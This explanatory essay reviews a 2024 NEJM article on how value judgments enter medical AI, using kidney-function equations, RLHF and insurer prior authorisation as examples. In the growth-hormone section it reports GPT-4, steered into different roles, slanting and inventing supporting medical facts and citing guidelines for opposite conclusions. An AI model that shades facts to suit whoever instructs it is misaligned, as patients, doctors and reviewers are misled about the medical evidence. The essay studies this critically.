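# "Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values" (Yu, Healey, Leong, Kohane and Manrai, 2024)

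## What does the article argue, and how do values get into a medical model?

*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* is a review article by Kun-Hsing Yu, Elizabeth Healey, Tze-Yun Leong, Isaac Kohane and Arjun Manrai, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 30 May 2024 as part of the journal's "AI in Medicine" series. Leong works at the National University of Singapore and the other four at Harvard Medical School. The article uses earlier research and a few worked cases to argue that value judgments enter every predictive model in medicine, from a one-line equation to a chatbot.

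Much of the worry about medical AI concerns mistakes, such as a model inventing a fact or changing its answer when the user rewords the question. The authors ask what problems would remain if engineers fixed these mistakes. A model that made no factual errors would still have to weigh a small benefit against a rare harm, and how it did so would depend on somebody's priorities. The authors define "human values" as the principles, standards and preferences that reflect people's goals and guide what they do. "Alignment" is the degree to which an AI system's behaviour matches those values. The authors treat the problem as an old one that the founders of medical decision analysis faced in the 1950s, when they separated the chance of an outcome from its worth to the patient.

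The definition is so broad that almost any choice a model's builder makes could count as a value judgment, which would make the thesis trivially true. The thesis is substantive when two defensible choices lead to different treatment for the same patient and more data would not show which choice to prefer.

### Three points of entry

The authors sort the choices into three stages: training data, model development and model use. At each stage they ask questions that apply to an old clinical formula as much as to a new AI model.

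Yu and colleagues ask how representative the training data are and what biases cleaning and filtering introduced. People chose which regions' inhabitants define a "normal" result on a lung-function test and which patients' chest X-rays trained an image-reading program. During development, builders decide what the model should predict, how large an error they will tolerate, and whether the model will use race or another protected attribute, directly or through a proxy.

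Questions about use concern the limits within which people should rely on the model and the consequences of its errors. For example, the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer, needs a cut-off. Lowering it catches more cancers but sends more healthy men for biopsies. Researchers can run a trial to count the missed cancers and needless biopsies at any cut-off, but those counts don't determine how many needless biopsies are worth accepting to avoid one missed cancer.

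Researchers already know well that biased training data can bring values into a model, but Yu and colleagues think the other ways values get in receive too little attention. They also point out that AI can reduce bias. In a 2021 study they cite, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues applied deep learning to knee X-rays and found features that radiologists' standard severity grades did not capture. Those features accounted for part of a previously unexplained difference in pain between Black and White patients.

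### A kidney equation

The paper's simplest example is the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which indicates how much blood the kidneys filter per minute. Measuring the true rate means giving the patient a marker substance and tracking how fast the kidneys clear it. Because this is burdensome, laboratories use an equation to estimate the rate from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Doctors use the estimate to diagnose and stage chronic kidney disease, set drug doses and decide who qualifies for a transplant. Yu and colleagues concede that such an equation hardly counts as AI, but it is a useful example because a reader can see every part of it.

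For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 version of the equation reads:

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if he is Black

The equation's developers fitted these numbers to data from 8,254 people in ten studies. Just under a third were Black. Only 353 were Hispanic and 100 Asian, and the equation put both groups in a single "non-Black" category, so its accuracy for them was uncertain.

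The group wanted its equation to be accurate, so it had to define accuracy. One of its main measures was the share of estimates that fell within 30% of the measured rate, a tolerance that the data did not determine. The 2009 equation reached 84%, compared with 81% for its predecessor. About one patient in six therefore received an estimate that was off by more than 30%, a level of error that kidney specialists consider acceptable for many purposes.

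The multiplier of 1.159 was also included for accuracy. Black participants had, on average, more creatinine in their blood than others with the same measured kidney function, and the multiplier corrected for the difference. Its effect on a patient depends on the cut-offs. If a White man and a Black man are both 30 and have a creatinine of 4.0, the equation gives the White man an eGFR of 19 and the Black man 22. In the United States, adults who are not on dialysis start to accrue waiting time for a kidney once their eGFR is 20 or less, according to *Frequently asked questions about implementation of the requirement for race-neutral eGFR calculations* (2023) from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national transplant rules. A hospital may register a patient earlier, but waiting time does not accrue until then. With the same blood result, the White man would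 start to accrue waiting time and the Black man would not.

A three-point difference in eGFR can change the time to transplant eligibility by years. The cohort study *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient for Race With Time to Eligibility for Kidney Transplant* followed Black patients with chronic kidney disease, whose eGFR was on average 4.8 points higher with the race multiplier. Without the multiplier, the median time for eGFR to fall below 20, the threshold for eligibility, was 1.9 years shorter.

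In 2020 major hospitals began to challenge the race adjustment, objecting that it delayed transplants and treated race as a biological fact. A national task force then recommended a new equation, published in 2021, that the same research group had fitted to the old data without race. For a man with raised creatinine, the equation is 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age. The group tested the alternatives on 4,050 other people, 579 of them Black. The table gives the median error in millilitres per minute per 1.73 square metres of body surface.

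| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
| 2021, without race, using a second blood marker | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |

Deleting the multiplier, as some hospitals had done, left the largest error, which fell entirely on Black patients. Refitting the equation spread the error across both groups, in opposite directions. Whether that made the equation fairer depends on the measure. The difference in median error between the two groups more than doubled, from 3.2 to 7.6, but the share of estimates within 30% of the true value went from 85% for Black participants and 90% for the rest to about 87% for both.

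The 2021 equation can also help some patients and harm others. It would give each of the two 30-year-olds a score of 19.7, so both would qualify for waiting time. For two 60-year-old men with a creatinine of 3.3, the old equation gave 19.2 if the man was White and 22.3 if he was Black. The new one gives both 20.6, so the White man no longer qualifies. In the group's projections for American adults, the new equation raised the rate of chronic kidney disease from 14.3% to 16.3% among Black people and lowered it from 11.7% to 10.3% among everyone else. An earlier diagnosis can bring earlier treatment, but it can also rule out a drug that is unsafe for weak kidneys when the patient's kidneys are strong enough for it.

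This is good evidence for the article's thesis, with one qualification. The last row of the table shows that when laboratories also measure cystatin C, a second marker in the blood, the error nearly vanishes for Black patients and shrinks somewhat for the others. Part of the apparent conflict between accuracy and equity therefore came from a lack of information, which a better test reduced. People must still decide who should bear the remaining error, because no test can settle that.

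In 2022, OPTN barred race from any eGFR calculation used for transplants. Since January 2023, hospitals have also been able to restore waiting time that Black candidates lost because of the race adjustment. To qualify, a candidate needs documents showing an eGFR above 20 with the adjustment and 20 or less without it, according to OPTN's *FAQs about eGFR waiting time modifications*.

Outside transplantation, the change is still under way. *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief from the American health policy organisation KFF, describes a growing number of specialties and institutions that have moved away from race-based tools. But *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) notes that health systems have adopted the 2021 kidney equation unevenly. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organisations were still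 calling for a switch to race-free estimates in medication decisions.

### Large language models

Developers train a large language model (LLM) on large amounts of text to predict the next word, then tune it to answer requests. Nobody can point to the equivalent of the 1.159 in such a model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI has not disclosed the figure for its successor GPT-4, the LLM in the article's main example. The article calls these models "inscrutable" because in most of them no one can trace how a question leads to an answer. The choices people made when building them are easier to trace.

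The first phase is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, including raw text from the internet. Developers choose that text and decide what to remove. For GPT-4, for example, OpenAI filtered out erotic material. Such filtering requires a judgment about what is inappropriate. After pre-training, the model may still be unhelpful or produce harmful text.

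Fine-tuning comes next, and the authors credit it with much of the useful and inoffensive behaviour that users see. In the first part, supervised fine-tuning, paid contractors write good answers to sample requests, and the LLM trains on them. In the second, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several of the LLM's answers to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns from these rankings to score answers, and developers then train the LLM to produce answers that score well.

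If raters regularly prefer answers that recommend more tests to answers that recommend waiting, the reward model will learn to score answers recommending tests higher. It will not record why the raters preferred them. They may have thought further tests were more likely to help, or they may have agreed with everyone else about the medical facts but disliked risk. A single score combines beliefs about the facts with attitudes to risk, which decision analysts had tried to keep separate.

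*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* uses InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model since superseded, as an example of how few people this takes. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built it with about 40 contractors, as they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Human raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

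OpenAI selected the contractors partly for how well they recognised and handled sensitive requests in a screening test, and partly for how often their labels agreed with those of its own researchers. Neither criterion concerned medicine, and the second meant that the researchers' judgment shaped the ratings before the main work began. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the labelling depended on value judgments, which the contractors' beliefs, cultural backgrounds and personal histories may have affected. Most contractors spoke English as their main language, and nearly all the instructions in the data were in English.

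InstructGPT shows that a small group can change a model's behaviour a great deal, but not whose values the model picked up. The contractors worked from detailed instructions, so the result may owe as much to the people who wrote those instructions as to the contractors.

Together, these stages produce what the authors call the default recommendation, which is what a model advises when nobody has told it whose interests or preferences to serve. Users can then change what the model advises by steering it with instructions, such as a role to play. InstructGPT already responded strongly to steering. When Ouyang and colleagues instructed it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. They thought its greatest limitation might be that it usually did what the user asked, even when that could cause harm.

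Doctors and patients will often use an LLM through a product that someone has customised, and Yu and colleagues count this customisation as another way for values to enter. A hospital could instruct its assistant to mention cheaper drugs first. A payer, meaning the insurer or public programme that pays for treatment, could build a tool on the same LLM and tell it to look for reasons to question a claim. Neither would need to retrain the model, and a patient might never see the instructions. To show how much such instructions can change what a model writes, Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 one case, a short 14-year-old boy who might receive growth hormone, and had it write as his doctor, his insurer and his parents.

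## What does the growth-hormone case show?

Yu and colleagues compare the 14-year-old with an 8-year-old boy whose treatment few doctors would question. The younger boy's height has fallen below the third percentile, so at least 97 in 100 boys his age are taller. When doctors gave him a drug that triggers the release of growth hormone, the level in his blood stayed under 2 nanograms per millilitre (ng/mL). He also has a rare mutation that disables the gene for the hormone. The authors consider treating him straightforward, since the injections supply a hormone his body cannot make.

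The 14-year-old has consistently been at the 10th percentile for height, meaning that one in ten boys his age is shorter. His growth hormone level peaked at 8 ng/mL, and his doctors know of no mutation or other cause for his height. His bone age is 15. Doctors estimate bone age by comparing an X-ray of the hand and wrist with standard images for each age. A short boy whose bone age is lower than his actual age often has extra years of growth ahead and may catch up, but this boy's bone age is higher.

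The boy's growth-hormone test result is low by the American standard but normal by the one used in many other countries, so it doesn't settle whether he has a deficiency. The body releases growth hormone in bursts, so an ordinary blood sample reveals little. Doctors instead give a drug that triggers a release and measure the peak level. In the United States a peak above 10 ng/mL counts as normal, while many other countries accept anything above 7.

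### What treatment could do for him

Trials in short children without a clear deficiency have found modest gains. In *Effect of Growth Hormone Treatment on Adult Height in Peripubertal Children with Idiopathic Short Stature*, Leschek, Rose and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned 68 very short children to injections of growth hormone or a placebo three times a week, for 4.4 years on average. Among the 33 whose adult height the researchers could measure, those who had received the hormone were 3.7 centimetres taller. The boy in the article has already done much of his growing and would be treated for about two years, so he might well gain less. Yu et al. say he might gain 2 centimetres, or nothing.

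In return, he would have about 700 daily injections and a small risk of side effects, such as raised pressure around the brain or a slipped growth plate at the hip. *Estimated Cost-effectiveness of Growth Hormone Therapy for Idiopathic Short Stature* (Lee, Davis and colleagues, 2006) estimates that treating a short 10-year-old boy for five years costs about $100,000 and can be expected to add 1.9 inches (4.8 centimetres) to his height.

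American standards weigh against treating him. In 2003 the Food and Drug Administration approved growth hormone for children who are short for no known reason, but only if they are among roughly the shortest 1.2% of children. The 14-year-old is at the 10th percentile, well outside that group. The Pediatric Endocrine Society's *Guidelines for Growth Hormone and Insulin-Like Growth Factor-I Treatment in Children and Adolescents* (Grimberg, DiVall and colleagues, 2016) advise against routine treatment even for children within that group and recommend deciding case by case. A doctor could still cite his peak growth hormone level on testing, which is below the American cut-off, but the same guidelines warn against diagnosing a deficiency from that test alone. The manuscript of "Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values", though not the published article, called the doses he would receive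 "supraphysiologic", meaning more than a healthy body produces.

Yu and colleagues call the case controversial and attribute at least half of the controversy to how differently the boy, his parents, the doctor, the drug maker and the payer would weigh the benefits and risks. That seems right about the boy's own choice, since he may want 2 centimetres of height badly enough to accept the injections. The question of whether an insurer should pay is less evenly balanced.

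### Three letters about one boy

In May 2024 the authors gave GPT-4 the same findings about the 14-year-old in three separate sessions. In one, they told it that it was a pediatric endocrinologist, a specialist in children's hormones, and had it ask the boy's insurer to approve treatment. In another, it acted as an insurance company representative replying to the doctor. In the third, it acted as the boy's parents, and they told it to write a letter "discouraging him from seeking growth hormone treatment". The article prints abridged versions of the replies.

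Writing as the doctor, GPT-4 strongly recommended starting treatment as soon as possible and warned that a delay could distress the boy and harm his physical health. Writing as the insurer, it denied the request, saying the evidence did not show a clear medical necessity. Its letter to the boy was much warmer. GPT-4 wrote that his parents loved him as he was, that treatment could bring unnecessary health risks, and that he should focus on things he could control, such as his skills and how he treated other people.

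The table compares what GPT-4 wrote about the same findings in each role.

| Finding | As the doctor | As the insurer | As the parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height at the 10th percentile | A significant and persistent deviation from expected growth | Growth potential within the expected range | One of the shorter boys in his class |
| Hormone peak of 8 ng/mL | Not in the printed extract | Not typically a sign of deficiency | Normal for his age |
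| Bone age of 15 | Advanced, so time to treat is running out | Advanced, so his growth is as expected | Not in the printed extract |
| Medical authority | Current guidelines support treatment | Standard guidelines do not support treatment | His doctors say the treatment is usually for children with a deficiency |

GPT-4 had the same numbers each time, but it changed what it presented as medical fact. It cited guidelines in both professional letters to support opposite conclusions. It also called the bone age "advanced" in both, although the prompt gave it only as 15 and not delayed. GPT-4 treated this as a reason to hurry when writing as the doctor and as evidence that nothing was wrong when writing as the insurer. Neither printed extract mentions the more relevant point that a boy with mature bones has little growth left for the hormone to increase.

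The doctor's letter is the least accurate of the three. It says the boy's height shows a deviation from expected growth, but a boy who stays at the 10th percentile year after year is growing at a normal rate. It also says treatment could bring him within the normal range for his age, but he is already within that range. The insurer's letter is closer to accepted practice, but it leaves out the disagreement over the hormone cut-off and cites coverage criteria from a policy that GPT-4 had not been given. The parents' letter includes a conversation with the boy's doctors that GPT-4 made up.

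These errors cause part of the conflict between the letters. That complicates the authors' use of the case, because their article is about the conflicts that would remain if LLMs stopped making factual mistakes. A more accurate model would have had to write to the insurer that the boy's height was within the normal range and that guidelines gave little support for treating him. It could still have argued that he was unhappy about his height and that a small gain mattered to him. The two professional letters would then have differed over how much a few centimetres are worth and who should pay for them, which is the kind of disagreement the authors have in mind.

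### How much the instructions decided

Two of the three instructions dictated the conclusion. Yu et al. told GPT-4 to seek approval in the doctor's letter and to discourage the boy in the parents' letter, and it did both. A human assistant with the same instructions would have written similar letters, and nobody would infer from that advocacy what the assistant thought was best for the boy.

Only the insurer's instruction left the answer open, because a company representative can either approve or refuse a doctor's request. GPT-4 wrote a refusal. It may have done so because insurers often refuse such requests in its training text, or because refusal was the better-supported answer for this patient, and one letter is not enough to tell which.

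The article reports no letters about the 8-year-old, whose case would have made a useful comparison. If GPT-4, writing as the insurer, had approved his treatment but refused the 14-year-old's, the medical facts would have explained much of the refusal. If it had refused both, the role would have been the more likely cause. The article also prints only one letter for each role, although GPT-4 can answer the same request differently from one session to the next.

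The authors say that GPT-4 would have a default recommendation for the 14-year-old but do not report it, so readers cannot tell how far, or in which direction, any of the roles changed its recommendation. The article also names the boy and the drug maker among those who could instruct GPT-4, but it includes no letter from either. The lack of a letter from the boy matters more, because he is the patient and the authors suggest that he might want the treatment.

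Yu et al. present the letters as an example of how users can steer an LLM, and one example is enough for that purpose. Later accounts have drawn broader conclusions from it. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), which reports a talk by Kohane, describes GPT-4 as assessing the case from a pediatric endocrinologist's perspective and recommending treatment. The article concludes that the model's "moral and clinical judgment" changed with the frame of reference. But the published instruction was to write a letter seeking approval, not to assess the case. The article also describes the boy's hormone levels as low, which is true only by the American cut-off.

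The letters do show, more narrowly, that GPT-4 could write a fluent professional letter for either side of a medical dispute from one or two sentences of instruction. It adjusted the supporting facts as well as the conclusion. A reader who saw only one letter could not have told that the same model had also argued the opposite. Doctors and insurers have always sent one-sided letters, but previously a person had to write each one.

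### Who writes the instructions

In practice, whoever deploys the model writes its instructions, and in an insurance dispute each side can deploy its own model. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes doctors using AI to prepare requests for prior authorisation, the insurer's agreement to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. Patients use AI to draft appeals. Of 93 insurers surveyed by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, 84% used AI or machine learning for a broad range of tasks, including prior authorisation.

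Insurers' instructions can affect a great many patients at once. In 2025 Kohane said that if authorisation rates fell by three percent across the system, billions of dollars could go elsewhere, as Harvard Magazine reported. He meant this as an illustration, but figures from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans, give an idea of the scale. According to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, these plans made nearly 50 million prior-authorisation decisions in 2023, including 3.2 million denials. If approvals had been 3% lower, there would have been about 1.4 million more denials. Patients and doctors appealed only about 12% of the denials, although more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. A persuasive refusal letter could therefore save an insurer money even when the refusal would not survive an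 appeal.

The best-known lawsuit over an insurer's algorithm concerns a different kind of model. UnitedHealth uses nH Predict, a program from its subsidiary naviHealth that compares a patient with about six million others to predict how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs, who sued in November 2023, allege that the company used it to deny care in breach of its insurance agreements. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, the health news site STAT reported on internal documents in which managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length. UnitedHealth has said it uses the tool only as "a guide". If managers did set that goal, the important value judgment was their decision to hold staff so closely to the prediction. The "90% error rate" often quoted against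 nH Predict is the share of appealed denials that the complaint says were overturned. Potter notes that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Those patients may have had unusually strong cases, so the 90% figure does not show how often the other denials were wrong.

The case is still far from trial. The court dismissed most of the claims but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth broke its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents about the program's development goals, its expected savings and whether it was meant to replace doctors' judgment, but let it withhold the source code, the data and the underlying medical guidelines (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). In a September filing, UnitedHealth Group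 denied the main allegations and opposed treating the case as a class action (*Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*, 2026). The court gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request class status and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Those dates may slip, because on 1 September the court asked both sides to propose further extensions (*Minute Entry*, 2026).

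American rules on insurers' use of AI deal mainly with who makes the final decision and whether that person considers the individual patient. Medicare Advantage plans may not decide medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores individual circumstances, and a health professional must review denials based on medical necessity. Several states have similar rules. Illinois lets only a clinical peer deny care as medically unnecessary, and Utah requires insurers to disclose their use of AI. *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's, 2026) lists seven new laws, including one in Alabama that took effect on 1 October. But most Americans with insurance through an employer are in self-funded plans, which federal law largely exempts from state insurance rules. Federal law requires these plans to give claims a "full and fair" review, but according to KFF, there is no official interpretation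 of how this applies to AI. KFF's May 2026 brief also reported that the Trump administration wanted Congress to override many state AI laws, and that the government was testing AI for some prior-authorisation decisions in traditional Medicare in six states.

The insurer's letter about the 14-year-old could satisfy much of this. GPT-4 discussed the boy's own hormone peak and bone age, and a doctor could have reviewed and signed the refusal. Under a disclosure rule like Utah's, his parents would learn that the insurer had used AI, but not necessarily what instructions it had given the model. An audit could uncover those instructions. Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect a reviewer's automated decision system at any time, and an inspector who could read the instructions would know whether the insurer had asked the model to assess the request or to find grounds for refusing it.

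## Whose values should a medical model follow?

An insurer that asked its model for an honest assessment would still have to tell it how much benefit justifies a given cost, and a hospital or a patient might choose a different threshold. Yu and colleagues find the same problem in how models are developed. Hired contractors help shape a model's answers, so the question of "which" values the model contains becomes a question of "whose". Values also vary between cultures. Yu and colleagues leave open whose values should prevail and go back to medical decision analysis, whose practitioners have spent decades trying to measure what people value.

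### How decision analysts measure values

In a decision analysis, a doctor lists the options and the possible outcomes of each. The doctor then estimates how likely each outcome is and gives it a utility, a number for how much the patient values it. An option's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability, and the doctor recommends the option with the highest total. Researchers have used the method for individual patients and for national policy, including American recommendations on bowel cancer screening. The result is less reliable if the list of outcomes, the probabilities or the utilities are poor.

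Many practising doctors are unfamiliar with decision analysis. Yu and colleagues do not expect LLMs to make doctors adopt it for diagnosis, but they think developers can still learn from how analysts obtain utilities.

The simplest way is a rating scale, on which a patient scores a state of health from, say, 1 (death) to 10 (perfect health). The scale is easy to use, but the patient does not have to risk or give up anything, so the score is weak evidence of what they would do when the outcome is uncertain.

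The standard gamble involves risk. Suppose an interviewer asks a woman with severe arthritis to choose between ten years with arthritis for certain and an imaginary treatment that gives her ten years of full health with probability p but otherwise kills her. The interviewer varies p until she has no preference. If that happens at 0.9, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, since full health counts as 1 and death as 0. Her utility for life with arthritis is therefore also 0.9.

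In the time trade-off, she considers giving up years of life instead. If she thinks 8 healthy years are as good as 10 years with arthritis, her utility is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. The two methods can give different numbers for the same woman because they involve different sacrifices. If she hates gambling with her life, she will insist on a high p, which raises her utility in the standard gamble. Her answer to the time trade-off depends more on how much she cares about the last years of her life.

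The answers also depend on how the interviewer presents the choice. The article cites a 1982 experiment in which Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, students and doctors to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. More people chose surgery when the researchers gave the chances of living than when they gave the equivalent chances of dying. If an LLM interviewed patients about their values, its wording could likewise influence the preferences it was meant to record.

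Clinics rarely have time to interview every patient, so researchers often send questionnaires to a random sample of the population and calculate average utilities. Doctors or policymakers then apply these averages to people who never answered the questionnaire. The average may fit a particular patient badly, which Yu and colleagues see as a threat to individual autonomy.

### The boy's case in numbers

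A simplified analysis of the 14-year-old's case shows how people who agree on the facts can reach different decisions. All the numbers are invented. Suppose growth hormone has a 0.4 chance of making him 2 centimetres taller and otherwise does nothing for his height. The injections and rare harms cost 25 points whether or not he grows, and leaving him untreated scores zero. The score for treatment is then:

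chance of gain × value of gain − burden of treatment − value of the money spent

The boy values the extra height at 100 points, while the doctor values it at 40. The payer uses the doctor's figures but also assigns 50 points to the money.

| | Boy | Doctor | Payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the 2 cm gain | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Value × 0.4 chance | 40 | 16 | 16 |
| Injections and rare harms | −25 | −25 | −25 |
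| Money | 0 | 0 | −50 |
| Score for treatment | +15 | −9 | −59 |
| Chance of gain needed to break even | 0.25 | 0.625 | None |

The boy chooses treatment, while the doctor and payer do not. A model using the same probabilities could recommend either course, depending on whose utilities its developers or users gave it. Someone who saw only the advice not to treat could not tell whether it resulted from a low estimated chance of success or a low value placed on height.

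The break-even chance is the total cost in points divided by the value of the gain. For the boy it is 25 ÷ 100 = 0.25, and for the doctor 25 ÷ 40 = 0.625. For the payer it is 75 ÷ 40 = 1.875, and because no probability can exceed 1, no trial result would persuade the payer. Better evidence could end the disagreement between the boy and the doctor in some cases. If a trial showed that the chance of growing was only 0.1, the boy would refuse treatment too, and if it showed a chance of 0.7, the doctor would recommend treatment. If the chance was between 0.25 and 0.625, they would still disagree however precisely researchers measured it.

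A model that follows patients' average values can give some of them the wrong advice. Suppose a second boy values the extra height at only 20 points. By the same arithmetic, treatment scores 8 − 25 = −17 for him, so he is better off without it. The two boys' average value is 60, which gives 24 − 25 = −1. A model that used this average would advise both boys against treatment, even though the first had good reason to want it.

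With decision-curve analysis, which the authors mention as an alternative, researchers don't ask for utilities directly. They instead consider the probability of disease at which a doctor or patient would act. Someone who would have a biopsy if the chance of cancer were at least 10%, but not if it were lower, is in effect treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. Researchers can then compare predictive models across a range of these thresholds. This is less work than a standard gamble, but someone must still choose the threshold, as with the PSA test.

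### Combining the parties' views

To resolve the disagreement, a model could take everyone's values into account by adding the three scores, but the parties' points need not be the same size. The sum is 15 − 9 − 59 = −53, which counts against treatment. Multiplying all the boy's figures by five would leave his choices unchanged, yet the total would become 75 − 9 − 59 = +7, which favours treatment. Utilities show how one person compares outcomes, not whether the boy's wish for height is stronger than the payer's wish to save money. The sum also counts the burden of the injections three times, although only the boy would have them.

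Voting avoids comparing points, but it has its own difficulties. The article describes the nominal group technique, in which participants write down their preferences independently, discuss them and then vote. For the limits of such procedures the authors cite a 1950 paper by the economist Kenneth Arrow. His theorem, in the form now usually given, concerns a group of at least two people who each rank three or more options. It shows that no rule can turn every possible set of their rankings into one consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions:

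- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how its members order those two.
- No single member's preferences always prevail.

Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle, in which every option loses to another. Suppose the boy's doctor could treat him now, repeat the hormone test in six months and then decide, or rule out treatment. The payer's first choice is to refuse treatment. Its second is to approve the drug now, because it expects a second test to lead to treatment anyway, and it would then have to pay for both.

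| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boy | Treat now | Retest | No treatment |
| Doctor | Retest | No treatment | Treat now |
| Payer | No treatment | Treat now | Retest |

The boy and the payer prefer treating now to retesting. The boy and the doctor prefer retesting to no treatment. The doctor and the payer prefer no treatment to treating now. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. If the group first votes between treating now and retesting, treating now wins but then loses to no treatment. If it first votes between retesting and no treatment, retesting wins but then loses to treating now.

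Yu and colleagues cite Arrow in support of a "fundamental incompatibility" between the utilities of competing parties, but his theorem proves less than that. Arrow showed that no rule works for every set of rankings, but many actual groups have rankings that majority voting can combine. The theorem also does not apply to a choice between only two options, such as whether to treat the boy. The three parties can vote on that, and he loses by two to one. But the doctor and payer have no obvious right to outvote him on whether 2 centimetres are worth 700 injections, nor do he and his doctor have an obvious right to outvote the payer on how it spends other people's premiums.

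### Patients, payers and parents

The authors say it is unresolved which values should govern models in clinical care and the health system, but they conclude that everyone involved has a responsibility to make deployed models reflect patients' values and goals. Developers who follow this conclusion would know to ask patients, but patients want different things, and the conclusion doesn't address how to choose between two patients who need the same bed.

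If "Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values" leaves open whose values a medical model should follow, the companies that build and deploy models will decide by default, and the patients with the least influence over those companies are the most likely to lose. But a fixed list of values would not clearly have been fairer, since it would have imposed one set of priorities on patients who disagree with it.

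The case for putting the patient first is strongest when the choice mainly affects the patient's own body. People usually assume that their doctor is trying to achieve what they value. With AI, the utilities may instead come from the provider or a third party, as Kohane and fellow panellists noted in *How To Put The Missing Human Values Back Into AI*, an abstract for an American Medical Informatics Association session. In *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer*, the surgeon Weinstein (2026) argues that AI can calculate probabilities but cannot determine what they mean to a particular person. He is right about a model that has only the boy's test results. But a model could ask the boy what he wants, and doctors don't know this without asking either, which is why the methods of decision analysis exist.

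Payers and public programmes are also responsible for money that belongs to many people. *Healthcare's Alignment Problem* (Wachter, 2026) describes this as a principal–agent problem, in which the person making a decision does not fully share the goals of the person they are deciding for. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, imagines an Alzheimer's drug that slows the disease by several months and costs $250,000 a year. A model tuned to recommend anything that might help the individual would recommend it every time. He thinks models built this way would put the country on a path to bankruptcy, but making cost-effectiveness the default would bring accusations of "AI death panels" within a week.

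A payer could take the boy's wishes entirely seriously and still refuse to cover his treatment because it thinks the money would do more good elsewhere. Even if the payer accepted his own valuation of 100 points for the extra height, treatment would score 40 − 25 − 50 = −35, and the payer would approve it only if the chance of growing were above 0.75. The case for refusing is weaker when the savings go to an insurer's shareholders instead of to other patients' care, so a model's users would need to know what the 50 points stand for.

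Sometimes avoiding an expense is also better for the patient. Wachter's other example is a 45-year-old man who has had back pain for a week and has no warning signs. Guidelines advise against an MRI scan, which is more likely to produce a false alarm than a useful finding. A model tuned to protect the hospital from lawsuits, or to raise its revenue, might recommend one anyway. The patient and the people sharing the cost would then both be better off with a different model.

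*Medical AI's cost-benefit dilemma* (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026) describes Wachter's solution, which is for models to give clinicians several recommendations with the trade-offs of each. This would help the boy's doctor see that the advice depends on how much the boy cares about height. It would not settle who pays, and developers would still have influence because they would choose which options to list and how to describe them. McNeil's experiment suggests that the description matters.

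Respect for a patient's values also has limits unrelated to money. *AI-Assisted Decision-making in Healthcare*, an ethics paper that discusses a patient in intensive care, argues that doctors should consider the family's wishes but need not agree to highly invasive treatment that will not benefit the patient. It also treats efficient use of hospital resources as a public good.

For a 14-year-old, it is unclear whose preferences count as the patient's. Parents usually have to consent to a child's treatment, and they may judge it differently from the child. If the boy's parents valued the extra height at 60 points and counted the injections and risks as 45, treatment would score 24 − 45 = −21 for them. They might be right that he will care less about his height at 30, but growth hormone stops adding height once his bones mature, so he cannot wait until adulthood to decide. A model that followed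 "the patient" would need instructions about how much weight to give the boy's present wishes, his parents' judgment and a guess about what he will want later.

The values of whole societies can also change. Yu and colleagues describe this as a form of dataset shift, in which the data a model is used on come to differ from the data it was trained on. Because old utilities may no longer describe what people want, they recommend regular monitoring and retraining. Retraining on recent decisions is also risky, because those decisions can change for reasons other than values. If insurers began refusing growth hormone more often, fewer boys would receive it, and a model trained on the new records might learn that doctors and families wanted it less.

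### The Human Values Project

Kohane has since called for an international effort to record medical decisions by lay people and professionals from many backgrounds (*The Human Values Project*, 2025). Its central study would cover both what people choose (descriptive decisions) and what they think someone ought to choose (normative decisions). According to Mount Sinai's summary of a December 2025 lecture, Kohane said the project also measures how models respond to ethical dilemmas by default and how far developers or users can change those responses.

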